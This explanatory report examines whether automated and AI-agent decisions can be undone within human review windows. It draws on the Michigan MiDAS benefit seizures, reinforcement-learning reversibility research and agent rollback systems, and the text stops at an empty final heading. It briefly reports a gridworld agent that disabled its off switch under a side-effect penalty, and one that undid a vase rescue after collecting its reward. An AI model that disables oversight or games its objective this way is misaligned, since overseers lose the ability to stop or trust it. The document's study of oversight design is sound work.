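# Which AI decisions can still be undone after a fixed human review window

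## Review windows and what counts as undoing a decision

A review window is a fixed time in which a person may examine an automated decision and reverse it. Email programs, credit bureaus, benefit agencies and hosting companies all offer windows, which last from a few seconds to several weeks. Every window rests on the assumption that the earlier state can still be restored when the review ends. Reversibility refers to whether anyone can restore an earlier state, how surely, and how fast. Some governments already score it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a mandatory questionnaire for departments that automate administrative decisions, sorts systems into four impact levels based partly on how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

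Automated systems in credit and public benefits often use fixed rules or database matches rather than machine learning. Their records are still informative about AI, because someone whose payments stop has to go through the same notice, challenge and wait whether a rule or a neural network stopped the payments.

### One decision, date by date

Grant Bauserman drew unemployment benefits in Michigan from September 2013 to March 2014. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency was using an automated fraud-detection system called MiDAS. The news outlet Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that the state later acknowledged no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes what happened to him and another claimant, Teddy Broe.

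| Step | Bauserman | Broe |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 3 December 2014: the agency finds him ineligible, alleges fraud and demands $19,910 | 15 July 2014: the agency finds him ineligible; penalties and interest come to more than $8,000 |
| Notice | Two notices, dated 3 December 2014 | Messages to an online account he had stopped using |
| Challenge | In time, through the agency's website | April 2015, in writing |
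| Effect | 16 June 2015: the agency intercepts his tax refund | May 2015: the agency intercepts his tax refunds |
| Ruling | 30 September 2015: the agency declares its decisions "null and void" | 4 November 2015: the agency finds in his favor, having first rejected his appeal as late |
| Repair | The agency returns the money | The agency returns the money |

Bauserman followed the procedure. The agency took his refund 195 days after its decision, which should have been enough time to review the file. Instead, the agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back, and the seizure went ahead before the protest was resolved. The ruling came 106 days after the seizure. In Broe's case, the problem began earlier, with the notice. He could hardly protest a decision he hadn't seen, and by the time he wrote in, the seizure was about a month away.

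Both men had a right to challenge, but no rule tied the agency's answer to the date it would start collecting. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act*, in the version in force since 17 July 2026, gives a claimant 30 days from the mailing or personal service of a notice to protest it. The same section sets no deadline for the agency's own review, and if the review goes against the claimant, a new 30-day period opens for an appeal to an administrative law judge. The Act does deal with a problem like Broe's. When the agency finds fraud, it must look for other known addresses, including with the postal service, and it can reopen a fraud finding for good cause up to three years after the original decision. These provisions would help someone clear his name but would not necessarily stop a seizure in the tenth month.

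A "30-day window" can mean something different elsewhere. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, a credit bureau has 30 days to investigate a disputed record, starting when it receives the dispute, however long the error has been on file. The length of a window is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which event starts it and which step must be complete when it ends.

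A review window protects the position that existed before a decision only if notice, challenge, ruling and repair all finish before the point of no return, after which nobody can restore that position. A delay in one step can easily cancel out time saved in another. For example, a claimant who protests on the first day gains nothing if the protest then waits in a queue until after the seizure.

### Holding the decision or acting first

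During hold-then-act review, the decision has not yet taken effect. For example, Railway, a software hosting company, lets customers collect changes to their systems in a batch, which takes effect only when someone presses the deploy button. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company aims to put the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible". During act-then-review, the decision is already in effect while someone examines it.

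If a challenge succeeds during a hold, there is nothing to repair because nobody has lost anything yet. When review happens after the system has acted, people live under a decision that may be wrong until the review ends. But a hold usually expires automatically, so if nobody reviews the decision in time, it takes effect as it would have without any review.

A delay before a decision takes effect is a useful hold only if a pending challenge extends it. In Bauserman's case, 195 days passed between the agency's decision and the date it took his refund. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019, in an earlier round of the same lawsuit, that for a claim of this kind the harm occurs when the state takes the property. A ruling at any time before 16 June 2015 could therefore have prevented the loss at issue, but the state collected the money while his protest was still open.

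Some decisions are also hard to postpone. If a decision would take something away, postponing it lets the benefit continue or the file stay in place, but postponing a refusal still leaves the applicant without what they asked for. In April 2016, for example, Carmen Arroyo, a tenant in Connecticut, asked to move to a larger apartment in her building so that her son Mikhail could live with her after a serious accident. The property manager, WinnResidential, ran his name through CrimSAFE, a screening product that searches criminal records by criteria the landlord has set. The report came back "Record(s) Found", and on 26 April WinnResidential turned him down.

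*CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, describes what followed. The family never received the letter explaining the refusal, though the on-site manager told Arroyo the result. In December she learned the reason, a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. By April 2017 she knew the charge had been withdrawn. Connecticut's human rights commission held a hearing on 13 June 2017, and ten days later WinnResidential let Mikhail move in. Holding the decision would have helped him only if the landlord had kept an apartment free for almost fourteen months or let him live there in the meantime.

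The case also bears on where to send a challenge. Arroyo spent months trying to get her son's file from CoreLogic, the firm that makes CrimSAFE, which rejected her paperwork. The Second Circuit found that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal, because the landlord chose the criteria and made the decision. WinnResidential said in its answer to her complaint that it did not know the facts behind the criminal finding, since it trusted CoreLogic's reports. A correct file from CoreLogic would have helped Arroyo argue her case, but only WinnResidential could reverse the refusal.

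### The record, the money and the months between

"Reversed" can refer to three things: the decision as recorded, the state of affairs it changed (such as where the money or the data is), and the consequences, meaning whatever the person lost or went through while the decision stood. In both cases, the first two were reversed and the third was not. The agency reversed its decision on Bauserman on 30 September 2015 and then returned his money, but it could not give him the use of that money over the summer. For the Arroyos, the decision and the living arrangements both changed in June 2017, but the fourteen months before that could not be undone.

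The record of a decision, the money it moves, and its consequences stop being reversible at different times. An agency can correct a record years later if the law lets it reopen the case. Whoever holds the money can usually return it too, if they are solvent and willing. Consequences begin to accumulate the day the decision takes effect, and some become permanent almost immediately.

This is why it helps to distinguish restoration from compensation. Restoration means putting a person in the position they would have been in without the decision, and compensation means giving them money or another substitute when that position isn't restored. *Putting things right*, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's guidance for British public bodies that have treated someone badly, calls for an attempt at restoration first and compensation where restoration isn't possible. The European Union's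 directive on platform work follows the same order. It requires a written reply within two weeks when a worker asks for review, and "adequate compensation" where a platform cannot rectify a decision that infringed the worker's rights.

The line between restoring someone's position and compensating them is less clear than the definitions suggest. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman recommends paying interest on repaid money to restore the person's position, and this seems to put someone with savings roughly where they would have been. For someone who missed the rent, the same payment compensates for harm that has already happened. The guidance lists lost opportunity, inconvenience and distress separately, as losses to compensate.

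Michigan's $20 million settlement had one fund for economic losses and another for hardship. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), the court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, with payments due by the end of March. Approval came more than nine years after Bauserman's notices. The claimants' lawyer told Bridge Michigan that all members of the class, about 3,200 people, would receive more than 100 percent of their losses. Even a payment larger than the sum taken can fall short of restoration, and the attorney general, Dana Nessel, conceded in *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023) that the settlement "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced".

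### Four invented cases

Suppose an agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools such as databases, email or payment services, is clearing space on a company's server. At ten on Monday morning it deletes a folder containing a draft contract. A colleague notices on Wednesday and restores the folder from Sunday night's backup. This reverses the decision and recovers everything except two hours of edits made on Monday morning. If nobody needed the contract before Wednesday, those edits are the only loss. If the contract was needed for a bid due at noon on Tuesday, the company also lost the bid. A soft delete, which hides data but keeps it recoverable for a set time (48 hours at Railway, Abdelwahab writes), would have saved the Monday edits but not the bid.

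The agent then emails one client's prices to another. Gmail's Undo Send gives the user five seconds by default, and 30 at most, to cancel an email (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). Despite the name, this is hold-then-act review, because Gmail doesn't send the message until the time is up. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns staff and students that there is no other way to recall an email after that. The company can still disown the email, apologize and ask the recipient to delete it, but this reverses only the decision, since the recipient will still have seen the prices. The window closes almost exactly when the email can no longer be recalled, so nobody will misjudge how long they have.

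Suppose a lender's scoring system refuses a couple a loan on 1 March because their credit file contains a stranger's debt. The bureau receives their dispute on 4 March and corrects the file on 2 April, within its 30-day limit, and the lender approves the loan a week later. Everyone has met every deadline, and the couple now have the loan they should have had, so the decision and the state of affairs have both been put right. But they have lost the house they wanted, because the seller accepted another offer on 20 March. A faster ruling or a seller willing to wait would have helped them, but rules about credit files don't bind the seller.

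A mismatch in an income database ends a mother's food benefit on 1 June. She appeals, wins, and on 13 July receives all the missed payments at once. The money doesn't make up for any meals she missed in June, or cover any late fee she incurred by skipping a bill to buy food. The harm from losing a food benefit may become irreversible within days of the first missed payment, far sooner than most appeals could finish. Aid pending appeal, which continues benefit payments while a cut is being appealed, would have changed the outcome. It is a form of hold-then-act review, and it moves the risk to the agency, which may struggle to recover six weeks of payments if the cut turns out to be correct.

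### Why an agent's speed matters

When a chatbot recommends deleting a folder, the user still has to delete it, but an agent with access to the server can delete it itself. DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, an announcement from a German AI research center, describes agents as systems with access to external tools, such as web browsers, that perform tasks independently, and notes that people have less control over agents' actions. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a legal blog's summary of the same report, says that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

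An agent's speed alone doesn't always shorten the time available to undo a decision. A backup kept for a week lasts that long whether a person or an agent deleted the file. The problem is that an agent can do much more in the meantime. People set review windows in hours and days because that is how long people take to notice things. Abdelwahab observes that agents move faster and take more turns than human users, and that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going where a person would stop and ask for help.

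Suppose an agent deletes a customer's record by mistake at 9:00. At 9:01 it treats the missing record as a closed account and cancels an order. By 9:03 it has refunded the payment and emailed the customer to confirm. A manager who restores the record at 9:30 is within a 48-hour review window but has undone only one of the four actions. The goods may have gone to someone else, the refund is on its way to the customer's bank, and the email has arrived. To undo the rest, the manager has to find out what the agent did after the deletion and then reverse each action separately, if the system involved allows it.

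## Measures of reversibility in reinforcement learning

A manager cleaning up after an AI agent would want to know which of its actions can still be undone, and for how long. Computer scientists were studying this question well before agents could send email, mostly within reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. The program observes the state it is in, takes an action, and receives the next state and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the program's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, so that it collects more reward. Researchers usually train the program in a simulator, where its early mistakes do no harm.

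Most of the experiments date from 2012 to 2022 and used simulated robots or gridworlds, which are boards of squares. They are outdated as demonstrations of AI, but their definitions are still in use. In *POLAR*, for example, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) scored the tool calls of language-model agents for reversibility before allowing them, with mixed results.

### Whether a way back exists

The simplest definition comes from automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one state to another. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) uses a classic planning language in which a state is the set of facts that are true. Each action is defined by the facts it requires, adds and deletes. An action is reversible if some sequence of further actions, called a reverse plan,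 leads back to exactly the state before it. For instance, archiving a file is reversible if an "unarchive" action puts the file back in its folder.

They work mainly with a stricter version, uniform reversibility, in which a single reverse plan has to work from every starting state being considered. Suppose an action marks a customer's account as closed, whatever its status was before. If one account was open and another was already closed, the two records look the same afterwards, so no single plan can restore both. When the requirement covers every possible state, an action fails if it sets any fact that isn't among its own preconditions. Undoing such an action requires a record of the old value, kept where the action can't change it.

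In these simple worlds, deciding whether an action has a reverse plan is NP-complete even when the plan's length has a polynomial limit, so no known method is sure to stay fast as the number of facts grows. Faber and colleagues' program looks for reverse plans of one exact length. A user who doesn't know the length can try one step, then two, and so on. If every step takes equally long, the first length that works gives the shortest time needed to undo the action.

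Planning of this kind assumes that every action has its intended effect. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) dropped that assumption in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Most exploration methods at the time relied on every state being reachable from every other, so that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A helicopter that has crashed while learning to fly is a counterexample. Moldovan and Abbeel called a policy δ-safe if a machine following it could return home with probability at least δ when recalled at a random time. If δ is 0.9, the machine should be able to return after at least nine recalls in ten.

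A trip counts as safe only if the program can also find the way back. In one example, a program assigns equal probability to being in either of two mazes, and the way back is through a different exit in each. A way back exists in both, but a program that commits to one exit will be wrong half the time, so the trip counts as unsafe. Carmen Arroyo was in a similar position when she spent months trying to get a refusal reversed through CoreLogic, which couldn't reverse it.

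Deciding whether δ-safe policies exist is also NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel used a cautious approximation that guarantees safety but rules out some safe routes. They tested it on a simulated Mars rover, using real height data for an area of two kilometers by one. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5, so any crater could trap it, and an explorer with no safety rule soon got stuck in one. Over 15,000 steps, explorers with δ at 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70 reduced the uncertainty in their maps by about 2.4, 3.9 and 11 times as much as the one with no safety rule. A guarantee of 100 percent was impossible on that terrain. It seems that an explorer learns much less if it gets stuck than if it follows a moderate safety rule, but that very strict rules also limit what it learns.

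Communication from Earth to the real rover took 16.6 minutes, a delay something like a review window. In that time the rover could travel about 20 meters at top speed, far enough to enter a crater, so a rule about craters had to be on board. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) later applied the same idea to each state separately. Its program enters a state only if it can safely return from there to the region already known to be safe.

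### Learning where the traps are

These methods need a map, or at least a probability for each possible map. Google Research's blog post *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* notes that judging reversibility requires a working knowledge of the environment's physics, which a program in the standard setting doesn't have. Other researchers therefore tried to have programs learn it from experience.

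Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together, one to do a task and one to put everything back afterwards. Before each action, the program checks the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover. If the estimate is below a threshold, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. In the simplest version, the estimate is the probability that a reset will succeed. This amounts to an instant, automated hold-then-act review of every action.

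"Leave No Trace" counts hard resets, in which a person has to step in and restore the environment. Its agent abandons an attempt when its learned estimate of how well it can return to its starting state falls below a threshold. In a small gridworld with traps, raising this threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 percent without lengthening the training. A simulated robot arm that pushes a puck reached the usual reward with half as many hard resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and also ended up with a higher reward, probably because it no longer spent training time stuck at the bottom until it was reset.

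The program has no independent test of whether a state is irreversible. It requests outside help, a hard reset, when the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row. On the puck task, allowing four attempts instead of one cut hard resets by a further factor of 2.5, while reward fell by less than a quarter. Some of the states it would have treated as irreversible after one failed attempt were evidently recoverable.

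Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the program can't learn to avoid a trap until it has fallen into it or a similar one. That is tolerable in a simulator, but hardly so for an agent with access to a company's payments. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, so a broken wine glass counts the same as a block pushed out of reach.

In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues estimate reversibility from the order of events, without human labeling. A film of a breaking vase looks wrong in reverse, but a film of someone pacing a room looks fine either way. Their program draws pairs of moments from its own past runs and trains a network to predict which came first. If the network is nearly always right about a pair, an irreversible step probably lies between the two moments, whereas if it does no better than chance, the program probably moves freely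 between them.

In simple test worlds, the method produced policies that never failed or that left no side effects, even without access to the reward. In one of these worlds, a program learned to cross a field without trampling the grass. The method was also tested on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Some other pushes look irreversible but can be undone, including one that takes at least 17 moves to undo. A program that judges by the order of events is likely to classify such a push as irreversible unless its past runs include the moves that undo it.

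Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, make a related criticism. The network learns from whatever the program does, so if the program has fixed habits, the network can mislabel reversible steps as irreversible and irreversible steps as reversible. For example, if the program always walks from the kitchen to the hall and never back, the network would label the kitchen as unreachable from the hall. The same problem could arise with an agent's logs. If no employee has ever reversed a certain kind of refund, the logs can't show whether reversing it is impossible or nobody has tried.

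A person can tell the program which states are irreversible, but labeling every state in a long run is tedious. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method that needs fewer labels. Once a run enters an irreversible state, every later state in that run is also irreversible. The person can therefore find where the change happens by labeling the middle state of the run, then the middle state of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A run of 1,000 steps needs about ten labels.

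| Simulated task | Labels from a person | Requests for a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a mug in its place on a table | about 1,020 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | about 2,080 | 124 |
| Running at a set speed without flipping over | about 8,750 | about 750 |

On the running task, a rival method that needs a label at every step used three million. PAINT also trains a network on its labels, and the program asks for help when the network rates its current state as more likely irreversible than not. The network can be wrong. In a maze, it marked everything except the path to the goal as irreversible, including places from which the program could easily have returned. These errors did no harm there because the program did not need to go to those places, but the network's ratings would be a poor guide to what a reviewer could still restore. Xie and colleagues also point out that thousands of labels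 are still a lot, and that nobody had yet tried the method on real robots.

Someone investigating an incident could use the binary search on an agent's log to find the point of no return in a few checks, provided they can tell whether restoration was still possible at any given moment. But an agent that has taken several actions may have passed several points of no return, and each would need a separate search.

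In both *Leave no Trace* and PAINT, "irreversible" means only that the program can't recover by itself. A person can still step in, for example by picking up a mug, and in the simulator this always works. Both methods address when to call for help, and they assume that the helper can restore everything.

### How much a step closes off

A measure based only on whether the starting state is still reachable does not register further damage once that state is lost. After a robot has broken one vase, breaking ninety-nine more does not change the score. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure that also reflects how much an action destroys.

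They begin with the reachability of one state from another. If the fastest route takes N steps, the reachability is γ^N, where γ is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. (When chance is involved, it is the average of γ^N under the best policy.) A state is perfectly reachable from itself, with a score of 1, and a state with no route to it scores 0. The penalty for being in some current state comes from comparing it with a baseline state:

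penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Here R(x; s) is the reachability of s from x. The formula averages the decreases in reachability over all states, counting increases as zero. The program subtracts a multiple of this penalty from its reward, so it may still take an irreversible action, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, if the reward is high enough.

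Relative reachability was tested in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved out, and a slightly longer one pushes it aside. Both routes lose the exact starting state, because even if the agent pushes the box back, the agent ends up on the other side of the box. A penalty for losing the starting state was therefore the same for both routes, and the agent took the shorter one. With a penalty based on relative reachability, it took the longer route, because a box in the corner rules out many more future positions.

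The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. One option is the starting state. In a second gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer, who will eat it if the program does nothing. With the starting state as the baseline, the program took the dish off the belt to keep things as they were. The other option is the state that would exist now if the program had never acted. This solved the sushi problem but caused another in a third gridworld, where the program earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt and break. After collecting the reward, the program put the vase back on the belt, restoring the outcome that would have happened without it.

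This second baseline is close to the usual idea of restoration. The vase example shows that restoration isn't always desirable, particularly when a decision did some good. Krakovna and colleagues got good behavior in all three gridworlds by comparing each state with the state that would have resulted if the program had skipped only its most recent action, and then following both versions forward to catch delayed effects.

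In a further test, which bears directly on human review, the program could disable an off switch that would otherwise have stopped it. Some versions of the relative reachability penalty led it to do so when used with the never-acted baseline. Being switched off makes other states unreachable, and a penalty that counts only lost reachability gives the program no reason to leave the switch alone.

The exact measure is practical only in gridworlds, because it compares all pairs of states. It also gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that people could supply weights, since we care about reaching some states much more than others. A company that has lost its customer database, for example, cares far more about getting back to a state where it has the database than about reaching other states.

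### Three states and a deadline

A small invented example shows how the score works and what it omits. Take three states, A, B and C, and a discount factor of 0.9. From the start, A, both B and C are one step away. From B it takes one step to reach C and four to get back to A. C has no exit. (Any stops on the slow road from B to A don't count as states.)

| Reachability | of A | of B | of C |
|---|---|---|---|
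| from A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| from B | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 | 1 | 0.9 |
| from C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With A as the baseline, moving to B reduces the reachability of A by 0.344 and of no other state, so the penalty is 0.344 ÷ 3, or about 0.11. Moving to C reduces the reachability of A by 1 and of B by 0.9, so the penalty is 1.9 ÷ 3, or about 0.63. This ranking seems sensible, because A can still be reached from B but not from C. Without discounting (γ = 1), B's penalty would be zero.

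If only three steps remain in a review window, A cannot be reached in time from either B or C, since the route from B to A takes four steps. The penalties are still 0.11 and 0.63, because the formula does not account for the window.

Discounting penalizes slow returns but doesn't set a deadline. A discount of 0.9 gives the same numbers as a window that has a 10 percent chance of closing at every step, and the 0.656 is then the chance of getting from B to A before it closes. Moldovan and Abbeel use a random recall time of the same kind for convenience. A legal or technical window, however, closes on a known date. A four-step return may be certain to work up to that date but is worthless afterward.

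A measure for review windows therefore needs a number of steps and a required probability. An action is reversible within k steps with probability p if some strategy, starting from whatever state the action leads to, has at least probability p of returning to the state before the action within k steps. Grinsztajn and colleagues similarly define a "degree of reversibility within K steps" as a probability. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a version of their rule that requires the machine to return within a fixed number of steps, but they didn't test it.

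In the example, the move from A to B is reversible within four steps with probability 1 and within three steps with probability 0. The required probability matters more when a return depends on chance. Suppose a return takes one step but each attempt works half the time. At least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. The action counts as reversible within three steps if the required probability is 80 percent, but not if it is 95 percent. For a misplaced draft, 80 percent might be enough, but a hospital would presumably want more for its patient records.

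The k steps also have to cover everything between the decision and the repair. In Grant Bauserman's case, k was 195 days and the ruling alone took 301 days, so the decision fails the test even though the final repair was an ordinary payment.

### Two illustrations with invented numbers

If the chance of restoring the earlier position halves every h days, it is 0.5^(t/h) after t days. After a 30-day review, the chance is about 0.1 percent if h is 3 and about 71 percent if h is 60.

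The formula also gives the longest review that meets a required probability of restoration. For a 90 percent chance, the review can last about 15 percent of the halving time, h. That is roughly 11 hours when h is 3 days and 9 days when h is 60 days. A 30-day window would be too long in both cases.

This calculation assumes that restoration is certain at the start, that the risk of losing it is the same every day, and that the repair happens as soon as the review ends. The constant daily risk is probably the least realistic assumption. It may roughly fit money that someone could withdraw at any time, but not a soft delete or a bid with a deadline, where the chance of restoration drops to zero all at once. In those cases the outcome depends only on whether the repair comes before the cutoff, so an average rate of decline would be misleading.

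The second calculation is about when to hold a decision until someone has reviewed it. Imagine 10,000 automated decisions with an error rate of 2 percent, so that 200 are wrong. Reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, which is 120. (This share is invented too, and real reviewers may do much better or worse.) For half of those 120, the point of no return would have come before the end of the review if the decisions had taken effect at once. Each of these 60 errors would have done lasting harm worth $10,000. Holding all the decisions prevents $600,000 of harm, or $60 per decision:

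2% × 60% × 50% × $10,000 = $60

Holding decisions is worthwhile if it costs less than $60 per decision. That cost applies to all 10,000 decisions, including the 9,800 correct ones that are delayed.

The calculation compares the same review before and after the decision takes effect, and counts only what differs. Errors that reviewers miss cause harm either way. Errors that they catch in time are assumed to cause no harm in the meantime and to be fully reversible at no cost, which favors act-then-review. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally good in both arrangements, that an error's chance of being caught doesn't depend on how fast or harmful it is, and that the hold lasts until the review is over. If the hold expires after two days and the review takes ten, most of the $60 is lost.

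The first calculation supplies the third factor of the second. With a 30-day review and a halving time of 3 days, the point of no return almost always comes before the review ends, and the break-even cost rises to about $120. With a halving time of 60 days, it comes before the review ends about 29 percent of the time, and the break-even cost is about $35. The share of errors that reviewers catch has just as large an effect. If they catch only 10 percent, holding is worth $10 per decision, even though the errors are as common and as harmful as before.

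An organization can choose which decisions to hold. If it can identify a group with an error rate of 10 percent, holding one of those decisions is worth $300, which would justify a delay too long for routine cases. The same goes for decisions with unusually high stakes, such as deleting a whole database.

### An undo that costs nothing

*Learning to Undo* is one of the few studies in this line of research that let a program undo an action. For each action in each state, Sorstkins and colleagues keep a running estimate of how often the program has returned to that state within K steps. Actions with a low estimate incur a penalty. Separately, when an action turns out much worse than predicted, a rollback returns the program to its previous state.

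The new method was tested on two standard toy games, with 100,000 rounds for each version of the program. In CliffWalking, the player crosses a small grid beside a cliff, and a player who falls loses 100 points and starts again. The method reduced falls from 2.2 per round to 0.004. In Taxi, the player collects and delivers a passenger, and loses ten points for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. The method reduced these illegal moves from 110 per round to 0.07 and raised the average score from −1,653 to −567.

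When Sorstkins and colleagues switched off parts of the method, however, nearly all the benefit came from the rollback. The program scored slightly better in both games with the rollback alone than with the full method. With the reversibility penalty alone, it did slightly worse than an ordinary program with neither. Sorstkins and colleagues think the estimate misleads the program when resets and moves that change nothing are frequent. The estimate also reflects how often the program did return, which may be far less often than it could have if it had tried.

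The rollback is also unusually lenient. An ordinary move in Taxi loses one point and a delivery earns 20. Sorstkins and colleagues say that a rollback counts as a step in the score, but their figures for average steps, illegal moves and deliveries produce the score of −567 only if the 111.5 moves rolled back per round lost no points. The ordinary program made about 110 illegal moves per round, so the program with rollback seems to attempt them about as often, with the simulator removing the penalty each time. If every rolled-back move had kept its ten-point penalty, the average score would have been about −1,682, slightly worse than with no undo.

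Unlike rollbacks in these simulators, a real reversal usually takes people's time, payment firms may charge fees for it, and the other party has often done something in the meantime. The time and fees would be easy to add to a simulator as a penalty for each rollback. The other party's actions are harder to add because of how these simulators represent the world.

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and the next action. A simulator's state includes everything in its world, so a rollback that resets every variable to its earlier value makes the same futures possible again, and nobody in the simulated world remembers what happened. Outside a simulator, a rollback doesn't erase people's memories, so the client who received the wrong prices would still remember them.

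A designer could in principle include such people by adding to the state what they know and what they have promised. But each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so twenty of them multiply it by more than a million. The designer would also need a model of how each person responds, which is usually unknown in advance. The customer in the sushi gridworld is about as close as these experiments come to including such a person, and his only action is to eat the dish if it reaches him.

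Other people's reactions to a decision can make it easier to undo, as when the recipient of a misdirected email deletes it unread. Overall, though, reversal success rates from simulators are probably too optimistic for any decision that other people have had time to act on. The reversal can also cause new reactions. A customer who receives a mistaken refund on Monday and a demand for the money on Wednesday may pay it back and then close the account.

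## Tests of undo procedures for software agents

Sorstkins and colleagues tested rollback in single-player toy games, so only the program's own moves could come between a mistake and its reversal. Other tests use ordinary software environments, with files, databases and browser tabs, and in some, another person keeps working after the agent's mistake.

Suppose a training company asks an agent to move a course from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent edits the text file that contains the schedule, changes the date in the booking database, and emails the twelve people enrolled. Then someone notices that it moved the wrong course.

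### Checkpoints, inverse actions and sagas

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state at one moment. If the company saved the file and the database just before the task, it can restore both without knowing what the agent did. An inverse action reverses one change, for example by setting the course date back to Tuesday. It leaves the rest of the database alone, but it requires a record of the old date.

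Neither method works on the email, which is already in twelve inboxes. The company can only send a second email with the right date, and someone who has already changed a train booking will still have the wrong ticket. The second email is a compensating action, which leads to an acceptable state rather than restoring the earlier one.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a method for long database tasks that uses compensating actions. A database normally treats a task as one transaction, keeping all its changes provisional until the task is finished. If the task runs for hours, other users may have to wait for the same records. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) explains that a saga instead splits the task into smaller transactions that become permanent separately. If a step fails, the program typically compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.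 If the mail server had refused the message about the course, a saga would have reset the database and then the file.

In the example, however, every step worked. The agent had chosen the wrong course, which doesn't produce an error message, so the compensating actions wouldn't have started until a person noticed the mistake.

A designer can hold back the steps that nobody can undo until the whole task has been checked. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's local changes in a separate copy and puts outgoing messages in an outbox. It then checks the task as a whole and either releases everything or discards it. The researchers tested it on 45 risky tasks. In one, an agent summarizes a log containing a secret key and posts the summary to a chat channel. Without protection, a violation went through in all 45 tasks. Adaptations of existing defenses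 stopped the violation in time in 14 tasks, and Cordon stopped it in all 45.

Discarding the local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, so the technical undo is unlikely to be the slow part of a human review. The outbox is a form of hold-then-act review, and Chen and colleagues no longer treat a message as recoverable once it has left the outbox. *Janus* (2026), which presents a related system, notes that a person's approval in Cordon applies to one action, one destination and one period of time. That approval matters for mistakes like the one in the example. An automatic check would probably let the email through, since writing to enrolled people about a date breaks no policy.

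### Five classes of reversibility

Before a company decides which actions to hold for review, it needs to know which of an agent's tools have effects it can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes in *Can You Undo It?*, each with a suggested rule for the agent.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the outside state hasn't changed | Act alone |
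| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state, with no outsider having seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and knowable cost, that leads to an accepted equivalent | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes changes to access rights | Ask every time |
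| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, as with disclosure or the destruction of the only copy | Never act alone |

R1 requires exact restoration, which is possible only under three conditions. A version history or a copy made before the action must contain a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log showing the old course date might meet the first condition but neither of the others.

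None of the conditions refers to time, but each can stop holding during a review window. A backup can expire, an administrator can withdraw the agent's access, and a customer can open the page with the wrong date. A tool that is in R1 when the agent acts may therefore be in a higher class by the time someone reviews the action.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, into these classes. They put 333 tools (62 percent) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57 percent are therefore irreversible (R4) and only 15 percent are restorable (R1).

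These figures describe what the tools could do, which may differ from how agents use them. Each label reflects the tool's broadest effect, so a tool that can run any database command is in R4 even if an agent only uses it to correct spellings. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches, and left two unrated. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and six were lower.

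The sample included all 31 tools labeled R1, and only one kept that label on second review. Fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. It is hard to know which set of labels is more accurate, because there was only one reviewer, who was also an author and had seen the AI's suggestions. The disagreement still matters because R1 is the only class of actions with effects for which the suggested rule is act-then-review.

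### Restoring a file after a colleague has edited it

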